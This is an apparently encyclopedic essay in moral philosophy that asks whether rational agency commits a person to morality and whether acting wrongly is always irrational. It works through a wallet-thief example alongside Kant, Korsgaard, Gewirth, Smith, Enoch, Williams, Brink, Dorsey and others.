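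Narveson (2010), in *The Relevance of Decision Theory to Ethical Theory*, makes the more modest claim that it is rational to propose rules that promote cooperation and to help reinforce them in society, though not necessarily rational for each individual to follow them. The thief fits this description. He has good reason to want his neighbours to despise people who keep lost wallets, since he might lose his own, and to join his neighbours in condemning them. Narveson thinks that such reinforcement will typically make it rational for individuals to comply. Reinforcement is less likely to have this effect when nobody is watching.

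The philosopher Christoph Lumer agrees that moral conduct should be rational by the standards of decision theory. But he thinks that defenders of the ethics of cooperation try too directly to show that moral acts are rational, and that they have no account of moral value, which would rank outcomes from a moral point of view. He proposes to start with such a ranking, built from certain components of a person's own utility function, and then to rely on institutions and established social norms to give people further motives for acting on it. This would avoid the gap that Gauthier leaves around people with nothing to offer, if concern for their welfare is among the components. But the thief puts no value on the owner's welfare, and he knows that no institution will catch him. To show that he has reason to act morally, one would need an argument that depends neither on his present aims nor on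 his chances of being caught, and Kantians believe that they can find one in what it takes to act for reasons at all.

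## Does being a rational agent already commit one to morality?

The thief who keeps the wallet wants money, sees that keeping the cash will give him some, and keeps it. Many people regard this kind of reasoning as a neutral tool for getting what we want, to which morality adds rules about what we may want and do. Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant disagree. They think anyone who acts for reasons at all has already accepted principles that lead to morality. If they are right, the thief's mistake lies in his own thinking, and we can point it out to him without first getting him to care about the owner.

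### Kant's two kinds of imperative

In Kant's sense, an imperative tells someone what she ought to do, and it is either hypothetical or categorical. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024) gives an example of each. "You ought to exercise" is hypothetical if it applies to you only because you aim to be healthy. "You ought to make only promises which you intend to keep" is categorical because it applies to you whatever your aims are. If someone who finds a wallet ought to return it only because he hopes for a reward, the imperative is hypothetical, and it no longer applies once he learns that the owner won't give one. If he ought to return it because the money belongs to someone else, the imperative is categorical.

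Hypothetical imperatives depend on willing an end, which is more than wanting it. A man who would like to be fit, but has never decided to do anything about it, is not failing in any way if he doesn't go running. If he has decided to get fit, and running is the only way, he ought to run or give up the plan. Kant thought this needed no special explanation, because to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, and people bring things about by using means.

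Because a categorical imperative can't get its content from anyone's purposes, Kant concluded that it can require only that the principle behind an act, which he called a maxim, be fit to serve as a law for everyone. His formula in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is to act only on a maxim that you could also will to be a universal law. A maxim includes both the act and its purpose. Suppose you have lent me a weapon. I act badly if I keep it because I want it, but not if I keep it because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. There is also nothing wrong with keeping my own weapon because I want it. Korsgaard, who takes the example from Plato, infers that the fault lies in the combination of act and purpose.

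The thief's maxim is to keep someone else's money because he wants it. To test it, we imagine everyone acting on it. Kant's example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so making them would no longer get anyone a loan. The thief's maxim may fail similarly. Cash is useful to him only because other people treat it as his once it is in his pocket, and they wouldn't if everyone kept whatever they wanted. But he could describe his maxim more narrowly, as keeping lost wallets that nobody can trace to him. Everyone could act on that, and property would survive, though people would take more care of their wallets. Kant therefore has a version of the problem that Maurice's holiday raised for decision theory, because the verdict depends on how we describe the action, and somebody has to decide which descriptions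 are allowed.

### From freedom to the moral law

Even if the formula condemns the thief, a Kantian has to show that he must accept it. Korsgaard sets out Kant's main argument in five steps:

1. A rational will has to regard itself as free, in the sense that nothing outside it determines its choices.
2. A will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so a will needs a law or principle by which it decides.
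3. Since the will is free, this law cannot come from outside it. The will must be its own law.
4. If no outside law applies to a will, the only principles that apply to it are those that are laws because of their universal form.
5. So the categorical imperative is the law of a rational will.

To explain the first step, Korsgaard imagines that scientists have put a device in your brain that programs all your decisions for the day. You decide to spend the morning working, suspect that the device made you do it, and rebel by going shopping. Then it occurs to you that the device may have caused the rebellion too. Second-guessing the device will never help you decide, so to do anything, you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free.

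Kant was not satisfied with the argument. He thought that desire for an end explains why people are willing to take the means to it, but that nothing similar explains why a categorical imperative would move anyone. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he gave up looking for a proof and called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason". Korsgaard thinks categorical imperatives pose no special difficulty, because hypothetical imperatives don't get their authority from desire either. Wanting to be healthy doesn't require anyone to exercise, but deciding to become healthy does. On her account, both kinds of imperative describe what it takes to act. A person makes her action effective by taking the means to her end, and makes it her own by choosing on a principle she accepts.

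This leaves a gap that Korsgaard acknowledges. Kant still had to prove that the principles a person adopts for herself must be ones she would accept for anybody in her circumstances. Someone who always acts on the desire of the moment follows a principle of a sort, and so does an egoist who looks after her own interests over a lifetime. The thief could be an egoist of this kind. Kant later allowed that a person might reason perfectly about how to satisfy his inclinations without suspecting that there was a moral law. Kahn, in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, argues that two of Korsgaard's main arguments, including one that tries to connect Kant's formula with freedom in this way, do not provide the foundation she needs.

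### Why take the means?

Korsgaard also argues from the part of practical reason that even the thief accepts. Nearly everyone agrees that we should take the means to our ends, and the usual dispute is about whether reason requires anything else. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why it requires even this. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends.
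2. A requirement applies to someone only if she could fail to meet it.
3. If a person's ends are whatever she is most inclined to pursue, she can't fail. When she doesn't take the means to an end, this only shows that she was more inclined to pursue something else.
4. So the requirement applies to her only if her ends have an authority for her that doesn't depend on her inclinations at the time.
5. So there must be principles about which ends to adopt, as well as a principle about means.

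Suppose a woman has decided to learn to swim this year, but every Saturday she stays in bed instead of going to the pool. Most of us would call this irrational. But if her end is whatever she most wants on the day, then on Saturdays her end is to sleep, and staying in bed achieves it. We can criticise her only if learning to swim is still her end on the mornings when she doesn't feel like it.

This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who infers a person's ends from her choices. It is less clear that her end needs the kind of authority that would lead to the last step. Broome thinks the requirement applies to combinations of attitudes, so the woman could become coherent by giving up swimming, just as Jo could by giving up the murder. On this reading she needs to have made a decision that she hasn't taken back, but it need not favour anything worthwhile.

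Korsgaard also assumes that to choose something is to regard it as worth choosing. Wallace (2001) questions this in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*. People can be clever in pursuing things they think they shouldn't. A man who believes he ought not to smoke might plan an efficient drive across town to the only shop open at midnight. If he knowingly set off without money, he would be making a mistake about means, even though he thinks his end has no authority. According to *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant against readings like Korsgaard's, the norms of instrumental reason would hold even if there were no moral norms, and moral norms need their own proof.

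Korsgaard could answer that the smoker does momentarily endorse buying cigarettes, since otherwise the drive would be something that happened to him, like a sneeze. But if momentary endorsement is enough, the thief endorses taking the money in the same way. Her argument gives a reason to think that our ends must carry some weight against our passing moods, but it doesn't show that any of those ends must be moral.

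### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard has another argument, which is about where the value of our ends comes from:

1. Human beings can step back from an inclination and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. So to act, a person has to endorse the inclination, and she does this in the light of some conception of who she is, such as a mother, a scientist or a friend.
3. These identities give her reasons only because she is a human being, and human beings need some such identity in order to act.
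4. So if she treats anything as a reason, she has to value her own humanity, meaning her capacity to set ends and endorse them.
5. Other people's humanity is the same, so she has to value theirs too.

One could object that something can be a source of value without being valuable. Hunger makes food valuable to a hungry person, but it doesn't follow that her hunger is valuable. Korsgaard can reply that we can imagine being better off without hunger, but without the capacity to set ends, nothing would matter to us in the way that gives us reasons.

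The more serious problem is the later step from "I must value my humanity" to "I must value yours". The thief can agree that the owner's humanity matters to the owner exactly as his own matters to him, but it doesn't follow that the owner's humanity has to matter to the thief. Most parents, without contradicting themselves, care more about their own children than about anyone else's and know that other parents do the same.

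Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone doesn't commit a rational agent to morality. She argues instead that reasons were never private. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that a word couldn't have a meaning only one person could understand, because nothing would then count as using it wrongly, and she thinks the same is true of reasons. If I call out your name in the street and you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you should offer an excuse. When a student asks to see a teacher and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to consider both people's reasons together and reach one decision. And if a stranger asks her tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him, he realises that he would resent it, and so thinks that others have a reason not to torment him. He thinks so because he is a person, and since the stranger is a person too, he must accept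 that he has the same reason not to torment her.

But someone can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player knows why her opponent wants to take her queen, and she moves it out of the way. A swindler has to understand his victims well to deceive them. Korsgaard could say that the chess players have agreed on the rules and that the swindler relies on his victims' trust, so both depend on reasons that people share. This is true, but it shows only that people often share reasons. The thief can still decline to share the owner's reasons without contradicting himself.

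The point about resentment is more awkward for him. If somebody picks his pocket and he complains that they had no right to, he is appealing to a principle that he himself violated in what he did with the wallet. To stay consistent, he has to give up the complaint. He can dislike losing the money, as he might dislike getting wet in the rain, and run after the pickpocket, but he can't think that the pickpocket wronged him. Few actual thieves live like this, so the argument may well work against most of them, but it doesn't work against one who is willing to give up such complaints.

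Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would not show that the thief ought, all things considered, to return the wallet. *Rationalism in Ethics* distinguishes the weak thesis that people always have some reason to do what they are morally obliged to do from the strong thesis that they always have the strongest reasons to do it. Korsgaard allows that the obligations of our narrower identities can conflict with moral ones, and doesn't claim that moral obligations always override the others. So her argument by itself supports only the weak thesis.

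### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

In 1978 the American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered an argument that doesn't depend on any claim about where value comes from. Each step is something that, in his view, every agent has to accept about herself:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
3. I couldn't act successfully for any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
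4. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth thought that stealing from people damages their well-being, so the thief would be violating a right that he can't consistently deny.

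Many critics reject the step from needing something to having a right to it. Narveson objects that an agent needs only enough non-interference from others, not a right to it. If two people in a desert have one bottle of water between them and each will die without it, each can try as hard as possible to get it without believing that the other ought to hand it over. Gewirth answers that someone who denied that others ought to leave him alone would have to accept that they may interfere with him, which he can't do while regarding his freedom as necessary. But a person can accept that others do no wrong by interfering and still do everything he can to stop them, just as boxers accept that their opponents may hit them and still defend themselves.

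Gewirth also emphasises that the right in step 4 is prudential, because I claim it on the basis of my own needs and not a moral principle. This makes the claim easier to accept, but it only commits me to agreeing that you will claim a right on the basis of your needs. I don't have to respect your claim, just as the owner's need for his money didn't become the thief's concern in Korsgaard's argument. Gewirth can reply that if being an agent is a sufficient ground for my right, it is a sufficient ground for yours. That is correct if the ground holds from everyone's point of view, but then my original claim was already a moral one, and an egoist could have refused to make it.

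### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith (a different Smith from the one who wrote about Dr Jill's patient) doesn't ask what agents have to claim. He asks what a person would want if she were fully rational, and argues that all of us would converge on certain desires. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013) he begins with the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. There are no good or bad pebbles, but a good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals reliably without getting caught. Smith thinks that agents have a standard too:

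1. An agent is someone who can find out about the world and satisfy her desires in it, so an ideal agent has both capacities and uses them to the full.
2. The two can conflict. For example, a mother who wants to believe that her son is honest, whether he is or not, can satisfy this desire only by ignoring evidence.
3. A mind without such conflicts is more coherent and therefore more ideal. So an ideal agent has an overriding desire not to interfere with her own ability to find things out, either now or later.
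4. For similar reasons, she has an overriding desire not to interfere with her ability to satisfy her desires, and to make sure that she will still have both capacities later.
5. It would be arbitrary to care only about her own capacities, so she also wants to protect other people's.
6. What a person has reason to want is what she would want if she were ideal. So everyone has reason not to interfere with other people, and to help them keep their capacities.

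If this argument works, Smith can answer Hume, who saw nothing irrational in any basic desire. Critics are most likely to reject the claim that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care only about her own capacities. Smith began with a conflict inside one mind, that of the mother who deceives herself, and a thief who deceives the owner has no such conflict. Smith can reply that his argument already goes beyond such conflicts. Someone who doesn't care whether she will be able to think clearly next year need not be in conflict with herself today, yet we are inclined to call her irrational. If rationality requires her to care about her own future capacities, it is fair to ask why it doesn't also require her to care about other people's.

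The thief could reply that he will be the person who wakes up in his bed next year, but he will never be the owner. Or he could deny that it is irrational to neglect one's own future, which is consistent, though hard to believe. So Smith's argument puts some pressure on people who think imprudence is irrational but selfishness is not, because they have to explain why the difference between two people matters more than the difference between two times. But the first reply looks like a reasonable start on an explanation, and Smith would have to show that it fails.

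Sharon Street denies that fully rational people would converge on the same values. Her best-known example is an ideally coherent Caligula who knows all the relevant facts and values torturing people for fun above everything else. In Street's view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values, whatever they are. Greif's *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) describes this as a theory that purports to make no substantive assumptions about what matters, but still allows people to be mistaken about their reasons. For example, someone might overlook what her own values imply. Caligula has made no such mistake, so on this view he has conclusive reason to torture people.

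Smith would reply that Caligula isn't fully coherent, because he lacks the desire not to interfere with other people's capacities. But Street means only that Caligula's attitudes are consistent with each other, and we have no reason to add the missing desire unless Smith has already shown that caring only about oneself is arbitrary. Many people find it incredible that Caligula has good reason to torture his victims, and take this to refute Street's theory, but she accepts that he does. The implausibility of that conclusion counts against her view, but it doesn't help the Kantian find Caligula's mistake, and a thief who doesn't care much about strangers is far more ordinary than Caligula.

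### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Smith both try to derive reasons from what is involved in being an agent, an approach called constitutivism. David Enoch objects to every version of it. Someone who doesn't try for checkmate isn't really playing chess, but this gives her no reason to try unless she has a reason to play. Similarly, even if Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity, the thief can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", Enoch's word for a being very much like an agent but without the feature the constitutivist has picked out. He can then ask why he should be an agent instead.

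Constitutivists usually answer that we can give up chess but not agency. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and is therefore an agent. Enoch thinks this doesn't help, because something can be inescapable without having authority over us. If a jailer made a prisoner play chess every day, that would not give the prisoner a reason to care about winning.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to answer Enoch's question, because the nature of agency might give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right, since you can have a reason to take your hand off a hot stove without having a reason to be a creature that feels pain.

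The constitutivist still has to say what an agent is. If an agent is anyone who adopts ends and takes the means to them, the thief can't avoid being one, but nothing follows about how he should treat the owner. If an agent is someone who acts only on principles she could accept for everyone, a lot follows about how to treat the owner, but the thief is not an agent in this sense and seems to manage without being one. The claims that I must value your humanity, respect your rights or protect your capacities all depend on the second definition, which the thief does not have to accept.

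### Reasons and a person's own motives

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from the motives she already has. He understood motives broadly, to include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. Deliberation can also correct mistakes, so a woman who wants gin and believes a glass of petrol is gin has no reason to drink it, although she thinks she does. His argument was that a reason must be something a person could act on. On his view, if no sound reasoning could take the thief from what he cares about to returning the wallet, then telling him that he has a reason to return it only expresses our disapproval.

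On this view, whether the thief has a reason to return the money depends on his motives. Perhaps he remembers how it felt to lose his own wallet, or wants to be somebody his daughter could admire. If so, clear reflection might lead him to return the money, and he has a reason to do so even if he hasn't thought of it yet. If he has no motive of this kind, he has no reason to return it. We could still call him dishonest and make him give the money back, but we couldn't accuse him of overlooking a reason.

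Some philosophers reject Williams's condition. They say that evidence can give us new beliefs without the help of a prior desire, and that recognising a reason might give us new intentions in the same way. Korsgaard's reply is more interesting because she accepts that reasons must be able to motivate a rational person, but points out that this doesn't tell us what can motivate rational people. If Kant was right, sound deliberation could lead anybody to morality, and the thief's reason to return the wallet would meet Williams's condition. So Williams doesn't refute Kant, but he does make it clear that a Kantian has to provide a line of reasoning the thief could follow from what he now believes and wants. But the arguments from Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith all ask the thief to accept something about other people that he can consistently refuse.

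### The authority of instrumental reason

Even if no line of reasoning leads from rational agency to morality, Korsgaard's work on instrumental reason would still matter. It shows that the principle of taking the means to our ends is not itself a hypothetical imperative. The principle applies to every rational person, whatever she wants. A woman who stays in bed on Saturdays instead of carrying out her plans can't excuse herself by saying that she has no interest in carrying them out.

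This undermines a common argument against the thief's critics, which is that no requirement of reason could apply to someone regardless of what he wants. Anyone who believes this has to reject the instrumental principle as well as morality. They also have to reject transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory, if these are requirements on people who would rather ignore them. Some philosophers, perhaps including Hume, accept this. But they can no longer use decision theory to call any choice irrational. If a thief wanted the cash more than anything, but knowingly threw the wallet in a river because he couldn't be bothered to open it, they would have to regard him as no less rational than a thief who spent the money.

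Most people who doubt that the thief is irrational don't want to give up this much. They could say that the instrumental principle is special because it serves whatever aims a person already has, while morality may require him to act against all of them. This difference is real and helps explain why the principle is so much easier to accept. But the thief can no longer dismiss the owner's claim merely because it doesn't depend on what he wants, since the principle he followed when he kept the money doesn't depend on that either.

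## Is it always irrational to act wrongly?

None of the arguments from rational agency shows that the thief must accept the owner's loss as a reason to return the wallet. But people can believe it is a reason without proof, and most probably do. Suppose they are right, and that there are both moral and non-moral reasons. The thief then has a moral reason to return the wallet and a non-moral reason to keep it, since he could spend the money on himself. This doesn't settle whether the moral requirement to return it always overrides the non-moral reason to keep it.

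### Four claims that cannot all be true

Brink (1992), in *A puzzle about the rational authority of morality*, sets out four claims that each seem plausible:

1. Moral requirements, including duties to other people, apply to us independently of our aims or interests.
2. Moral requirements give us reasons to act.
3. A person's reasons depend on her own aims or interests.
4. There is no necessary connection between acting for others and any of one's own aims or interests.

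Together these claims lead to a contradiction. The thief ought morally to return the wallet even though he doesn't care about the owner, so he has a reason to return it. That reason has to depend on some aim or interest of his own that returning it would serve. But he may have no such aim or interest, in which case he has no reason to return it.

Brink treats familiar positions as solutions to the puzzle, and we can sort them by the claim that each one rejects:

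- Some relativists reject the claim that moral requirements apply to people whatever their aims. If the thief really doesn't care about other people's property, they would say, the duty to return it isn't his.
- Philippa Foot rejects the claim that moral requirements always give people reasons. The thief has a duty to return the wallet, but perhaps no reason to do so.
- Kantians reject the claim that reasons depend on a person's aims or interests.
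- Plato rejects the claim that justice can fail to benefit the person who acts justly.

The relativist's solution is hard to accept, because we would have to stop accusing the thief of dishonesty as soon as we learned how little he cared. Plato's solution depends on whether wrongdoing ever leaves the wrongdoer better off. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, describes Derek, who has one day to live and has always wanted to see Las Vegas. Derek beats up his neighbour, takes the cash the neighbour had withdrawn for his son's wedding present, and flies there. He won't live long enough to suffer from losing anyone's trust. A Platonist could answer that acting unjustly makes a life worse in itself. Dorsey replies that enough good things in Las Vegas, such as saying goodbye to a long-lost relative, could still outweigh that harm.

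People who think the thief has a reason to return the money, whether or not it serves him, agree with the Kantians on this point, though they don't need to accept Kant's arguments. But Brink's puzzle is only about whether moral requirements give us reasons, and other reasons can outweigh a reason. Dorsey uses "Authority" for the weak thesis that there is always some reason to do what morality requires, and "Supremacy" for the strong thesis that there is always decisive reason to do it. Between them is Permission, the view that there is always enough reason to do it, so that doing it is never irrational.

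Only Supremacy, the view most philosophers call moral rationalism, guarantees that the thief is irrational. If only Authority is true, the thief ignores a genuine reason but may still be doing what he has most reason to do. If Permission is true, an honest finder is certainly rational, but the thief may be rational too.

Some philosophers defend Supremacy by saying that morality would otherwise be one set of rules among many. Sarah Stroud points out that some people treat moral requirements as decisive, and she thinks this commitment would seem to lack a rational basis if moral rationalism were false. Dorsey answers that Permission is enough to justify these people, since it implies that they always have sufficient reason to do what morality requires, even if other people could reasonably act differently.

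### Rationalism without overridingness

Moral rationalism is easy to confuse with overridingness, the view that moral reasons defeat non-moral reasons whenever they conflict. In *Moral Rationalism without Overridingness*, Archer finds that philosophers have sometimes defined one and called it the other. Following Portmore, he argues that someone can accept rationalism while rejecting overridingness.

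In the fire case, the child's life is a very strong moral reason for the woman to enter the building. If overridingness is true, she has decisive reason to go in, however badly she will be burned. Most people think she can rationally stay on the pavement, so they have to reject overridingness. They can still be moral rationalists, because rationalism concerns only what morality requires, and they also think morality doesn't require her to go in.

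Archer gives the example of a man who finds a lost child on his way to an important job interview. Suppose he is morally required to help her find her parents. According to rationalism, helping is then what he has most reason to do. There are two possible explanations for this. One is that the reasons behind a moral requirement are strong enough to defeat any non-moral reason. Archer treats this as a weaker version of overridingness, since it leaves out moral reasons to go beyond one's duty. The other, which he calls the Constraint thesis, is that an act cannot be morally required unless the person has most reason to do it.

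Now suppose the interview matters more, because without this job the man will have to leave the country and his family. Suppose too that the child is in a shop full of friendly staff. The man may now have sufficient reason to hurry on. If he does, the Constraint thesis implies that he no longer has a duty to stop. The child's need is the same as before, and it counted as decisive when the interview mattered less, so it could never defeat every competing reason.

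Archer argues that the usual grounds for believing rationalism support only the Constraint thesis. One of them is that moral requirements seem to justify what we do. Suppose Alice tells Jack that he is morally obliged to give a tenth of his income to charity, and then, when he does, accuses him of acting against the balance of reasons. Her accusation would be very strange. But it would be just as strange if the obligation existed only because the balance of reasons supported the donation, so the example is no evidence that moral reasons have a special power over other reasons.

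### Foot's argument from etiquette

Because moral requirements are categorical, many people infer that they have authority over everyone. Foot attacked this inference in her 1972 article by pointing out that etiquette also contains unconditional rules. One is that you should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and it still applies to a guest who thinks it is silly. Similarly, when a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring a guest into a certain room, he doesn't take it back on learning that the member doesn't care what the club thinks of him and will resign tomorrow.

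A rule of etiquette can apply to a guest whatever the guest wants, and we can still doubt that the guest has any reason to obey it. So the unconditional form of a requirement doesn't show that people have reason to comply with it. If moral requirements give everyone reasons, something else about them must explain why. Foot suspected that much of what people call the binding force of morality is a feeling that they can't escape it, which may come from how strictly we teach it to children.

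Her argument shows that the second of Brink's claims doesn't follow from the first without more premises, but it doesn't show that the second is false. The rules about invitations and wallets may have the same form, but somebody suffers when the thief breaks his rule. Korsgaard's work on instrumental reason is also relevant, since the principle of taking the means to our ends is unconditional too, and most people think it has authority.

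Dorsey disagrees with Foot about etiquette. He thinks that if an act would be rude, there is at least some reason not to do it. He also thinks that art and prudence give us reasons, whether or not morality is involved. There is a reason to give a performance if it would be superb, and a reason to do something if it would be good for you. If he is right, the comparison with etiquette no longer threatens the authority of morality, but rationalists then have to explain why moral requirements should always defeat all these other reasons.

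### Is it true by definition?

One explanation is that this is what "morally required" means. Michael Smith argued for a version of this view. He holds that rational people do what they judge to be right, and that we expect them to agree in these judgements and to judge correctly. We therefore expect them to do what is in fact right, and Smith concludes that our concept of a moral requirement is the concept of a requirement of reason.

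Dorsey objects that Smith uses "right" in two senses. It may be true by definition that a rational person does what she thinks she ought to do, all things considered, but not that she does what she thinks *morality* requires. The thief could judge correctly that keeping the wallet is morally wrong and still think he has enough reason to keep it. Smith would have to call him irrational, but whether he is irrational is the question at issue. Dorsey adds that philosophers since Plato have argued about whether wrongdoing can be rational, and that it would be surprising if one side had simply misunderstood a word.

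In *Two Senses of Moral Verdict and Moral Overridingness*, Hurley (2016) argues that both sides understand moral terms but use them in different senses. In one sense, an act is morally required if there are decisive reasons for it from the moral point of view, which is one point of view among several. In the other, it is morally required if there are decisive reasons for it, without qualification, and those reasons are moral. Rationalism, the view that it is always irrational to act wrongly, is trivially true in the second sense, but it is then an open question whether morality requires anything. Hurley borrows an analogy from Smith. Perhaps witches have supernatural powers by definition, but we still have to find out whether there are any.

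Peter Singer's argument about poverty shows how easy it is to confuse the two senses of "ought". He argued that affluent people should give away their money until they are near subsistence. Hurley notices that in *Practical Ethics* Singer first states his conclusion as what everyone ought to do, without qualification. Later he explains that he means only what we ought morally to do, and that he has not shown that rational people ought to do it. A reader who missed the later passage might think he had shown that too.

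Neither definition of "morally required" helps the critic show that the thief has decisive reason to return the wallet. Under the first, the thief is plainly required to return it, but we don't yet know whether he has decisive reason to. Under the second, we have to know whether he has decisive reason before we can say that morality requires him to return it.

### The argument from blame

The main argument for rationalism tries to connect the two by way of blame. Portmore and Stephen Darwall both defend it, and Dorsey sets out Portmore's version:

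1. If morality requires someone to do an act, she is blameworthy if she freely and knowingly doesn't do it.
2. A person is blameworthy for freely and knowingly doing something only if she did not have sufficient reason to do it.
3. So if morality requires an act, she does not have sufficient reason to do anything else.
4. If she does not have sufficient reason to do anything else, she has decisive reason to do that act.
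5. So if morality requires an act, she has decisive reason to do it.

In Portmore's sense, someone is morally blameworthy when it is fitting for her to feel guilty and for others to feel indignant, just as fear is a fitting response to danger. The thief acted freely, knew whose money it was, and has no excuse.

Suppose that the owner finds him after all, and he tells her that he had good enough reason to keep her money. If she believes him, it is hard to see how she can go on blaming him. She can wish that he had returned it, but Darwall thinks it incoherent to blame people while accepting that they were justified. This is a strong point in favour of the second premise. Dorsey finds the premise compelling in some moods, because he wonders what an all-things-considered justification would be worth if it didn't protect a person from blame.

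Someone who agrees with Foot could reply that the owner may blame the thief for treating her as if she didn't matter, rather than for weighing his reasons badly. She could then think that he had made no mistake about his own reasons and still resent him, as we might resent a cruel man without supposing that an argument would change his mind. This isn't obviously incoherent. A rationalist would say that her resentment includes the thought that he should have acted differently, and that "should" here can't just mean "should according to morality", since he already admits that.

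The first premise seems to hold in the wallet case, since almost everybody would blame the thief, but it depends on what reasons the thief has. Bernard Williams thought that a person's reasons depend on the motives he already has, and that blaming someone presupposes he had a reason to act otherwise. If Williams was right, a thief with no motive for honesty acts wrongly but is not a proper target of blame. The premise therefore holds only if the owner's loss gives the thief a reason not to steal, whatever he cares about.

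Dorsey rejects the first premise for a different reason. He notes that three propositions conflict: that wrongdoing without excuse is always blameworthy, that nobody is blameworthy for doing what she had sufficient reason to do, and that people sometimes have sufficient reason to do wrong. Rationalists give up the third, while Dorsey gives up the first. Portmore says the link between wrongdoing and blame is part of the concept of wrongdoing. Dorsey replies that blame could instead be linked to *rational* wrongdoing, meaning doing what one ought not to do, all things considered.

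Dorsey supports this with an example from Michael Slote, who suggested that someone might think Churchill's fire-bombing of German civilians was morally wrong and still admire him for it, as the act of a man determined to destroy Nazism. Dorsey himself blames Churchill, but he explains why by saying that the bombing killed a great many civilians and was not necessary to defeat Hitler. He would not need to cite these facts if unexcused wrongdoing were blameworthy by definition. A rationalist can answer that people who admire the bombing are probably unsure whether it was wrong, all things considered, and that the facts about casualties are what make them unsure.

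Dorsey also thinks the argument faces a dilemma. If we can know that all wrongdoing is blameworthy without knowing whether it is ever justified, then blame doesn't depend on justification, and the second premise is doubtful. If we can't know it without first knowing that wrongdoing is never justified, the argument assumes its conclusion. This seems too quick, because people might believe both premises on the grounds that they fit most of what we think about blame, and only afterwards notice what follows from them. But Dorsey is right that the argument can't settle the disputed cases, since someone confident that a particular wrong was justified will take it as a counterexample to one of the premises.

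### Minor wrongs and large personal costs

Dorsey offers three cases of this kind. In each of them a person has a strong non-moral reason to do something that may be wrong:

- Sarah has promised a friend that, as a political statement, she will speak to the Queen of England before the Queen speaks to her, and will call her "Queensie". Keeping the promise would also produce slightly more happiness overall. When the moment comes, she follows protocol.
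- Fred Astaire spent five weeks of exhausting work on a dance for the film *Blue Skies* (1946), which Dorsey considers his greatest. We can imagine that he neglected his family to do it.
- Andrea can study near home and comfort her parents, who are devastated by the death of her younger sibling, or go to a college halfway across the country. Staying would not harm her prospects, but it is important to her to leave, and she leaves.

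Dorsey believes that all three act rationally, even if they act wrongly. He doesn't think this is true of every wrong. If Astaire had broken a rival's ankles to get the part, the dance would not have justified it. But when the wrong is modest, Dorsey is confident that the person is justified even before he has worked out whether morality allows the act. He concludes that moral permission is not what makes these acts rational.

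Susan Wolf argued in the 1980s that always doing what is morally best is not an attractive way to live. Someone who spent every hour feeding the hungry would never read a Victorian novel or learn the oboe, and would be a duller person as a result. Dorsey adapts the idea to a food lover who spends a lot on fine cooking and a golfer who practises a single shot for countless hours. He suggests that we might praise them for sometimes ignoring their moral obligations. Wolf's examples count heavily against overridingness, since there is nearly always a moral reason to do something more useful than play the oboe, but they count much less against rationalism, because few people believe that playing the oboe is wrong.

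Rationalists can reply in all these cases that the act wasn't wrong. If Andrea has sufficient reason to leave, morality doesn't require her to stay. Dorsey calls this the reorientation strategy. Being sure that an act is rational before considering whether it is moral doesn't show that a rational act can be wrong. You can find out that a triangle has three equal sides without measuring its angles, although its angles must be equal too. Dorsey accepts that this reply is open to the rationalist.

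The answer is also plausible in itself for some of the cases. In Portmore's example of the cracked tooth, nobody would say that he wronged the student by going to the dentist. Ordinary morality already allows for how much a duty would burden the person who has it, and most people would accept that Andrea may have a life of her own. Sarah's case is harder to judge because so little is at stake, and a person might reasonably have no firm opinion about whether she acts wrongly.

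Astaire is the hardest case for the rationalist. People sometimes say that an artist treated his children badly and that this was wrong, but that the work was worth it. A rationalist has to reply that either he was entitled to neglect the children or he ought not to have made the work. If we imagine the children as adults, still angry with him, the second premise of the argument from blame seems to support the rationalist, since they probably wouldn't accept that he had good enough reason. But other people may think he did have good enough reason, and they don't seem to be misusing the word "wrong" when they add that the children have a legitimate complaint.

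Dorsey's general objection is that the rationalist must show that every source of non-moral reasons, including protocol and artistic value, cancels a moral requirement whenever it makes ignoring that requirement rational. Showing that prudence sometimes limits our duties is not enough. The rationalist also can't assume that whatever is rational is morally permissible. Dorsey doubts that a rule about addressing the Queen has any moral weight at all, and he is pessimistic that the rationalist can show this for every source of non-moral reasons, though he has no proof that it is impossible.

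### Duties that shrink to fit our reasons

If the rationalist's answer is right, non-moral reasons help determine our moral duties. De Kenessey, in *The Relation between Moral Reasons and Moral Requirement*, welcomes this. He compares two choices. In the first, adapted from Justin Snedegar, you can press a button that sends $1,000 to Oxfam or one that sends $999 and burns the remaining dollar. You are surely required to press the first button. In the second, you can spend Saturday raising $100 for Oxfam or playing video games. Most people think you are allowed to play the games.

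If duties depended only on moral reasons, it would be very strange that the smaller benefit to Oxfam creates a duty and the larger one doesn't. The difference makes sense once we count non-moral reasons. You have no reason to burn a dollar, but you have a non-moral reason to choose the games, since you would enjoy them.

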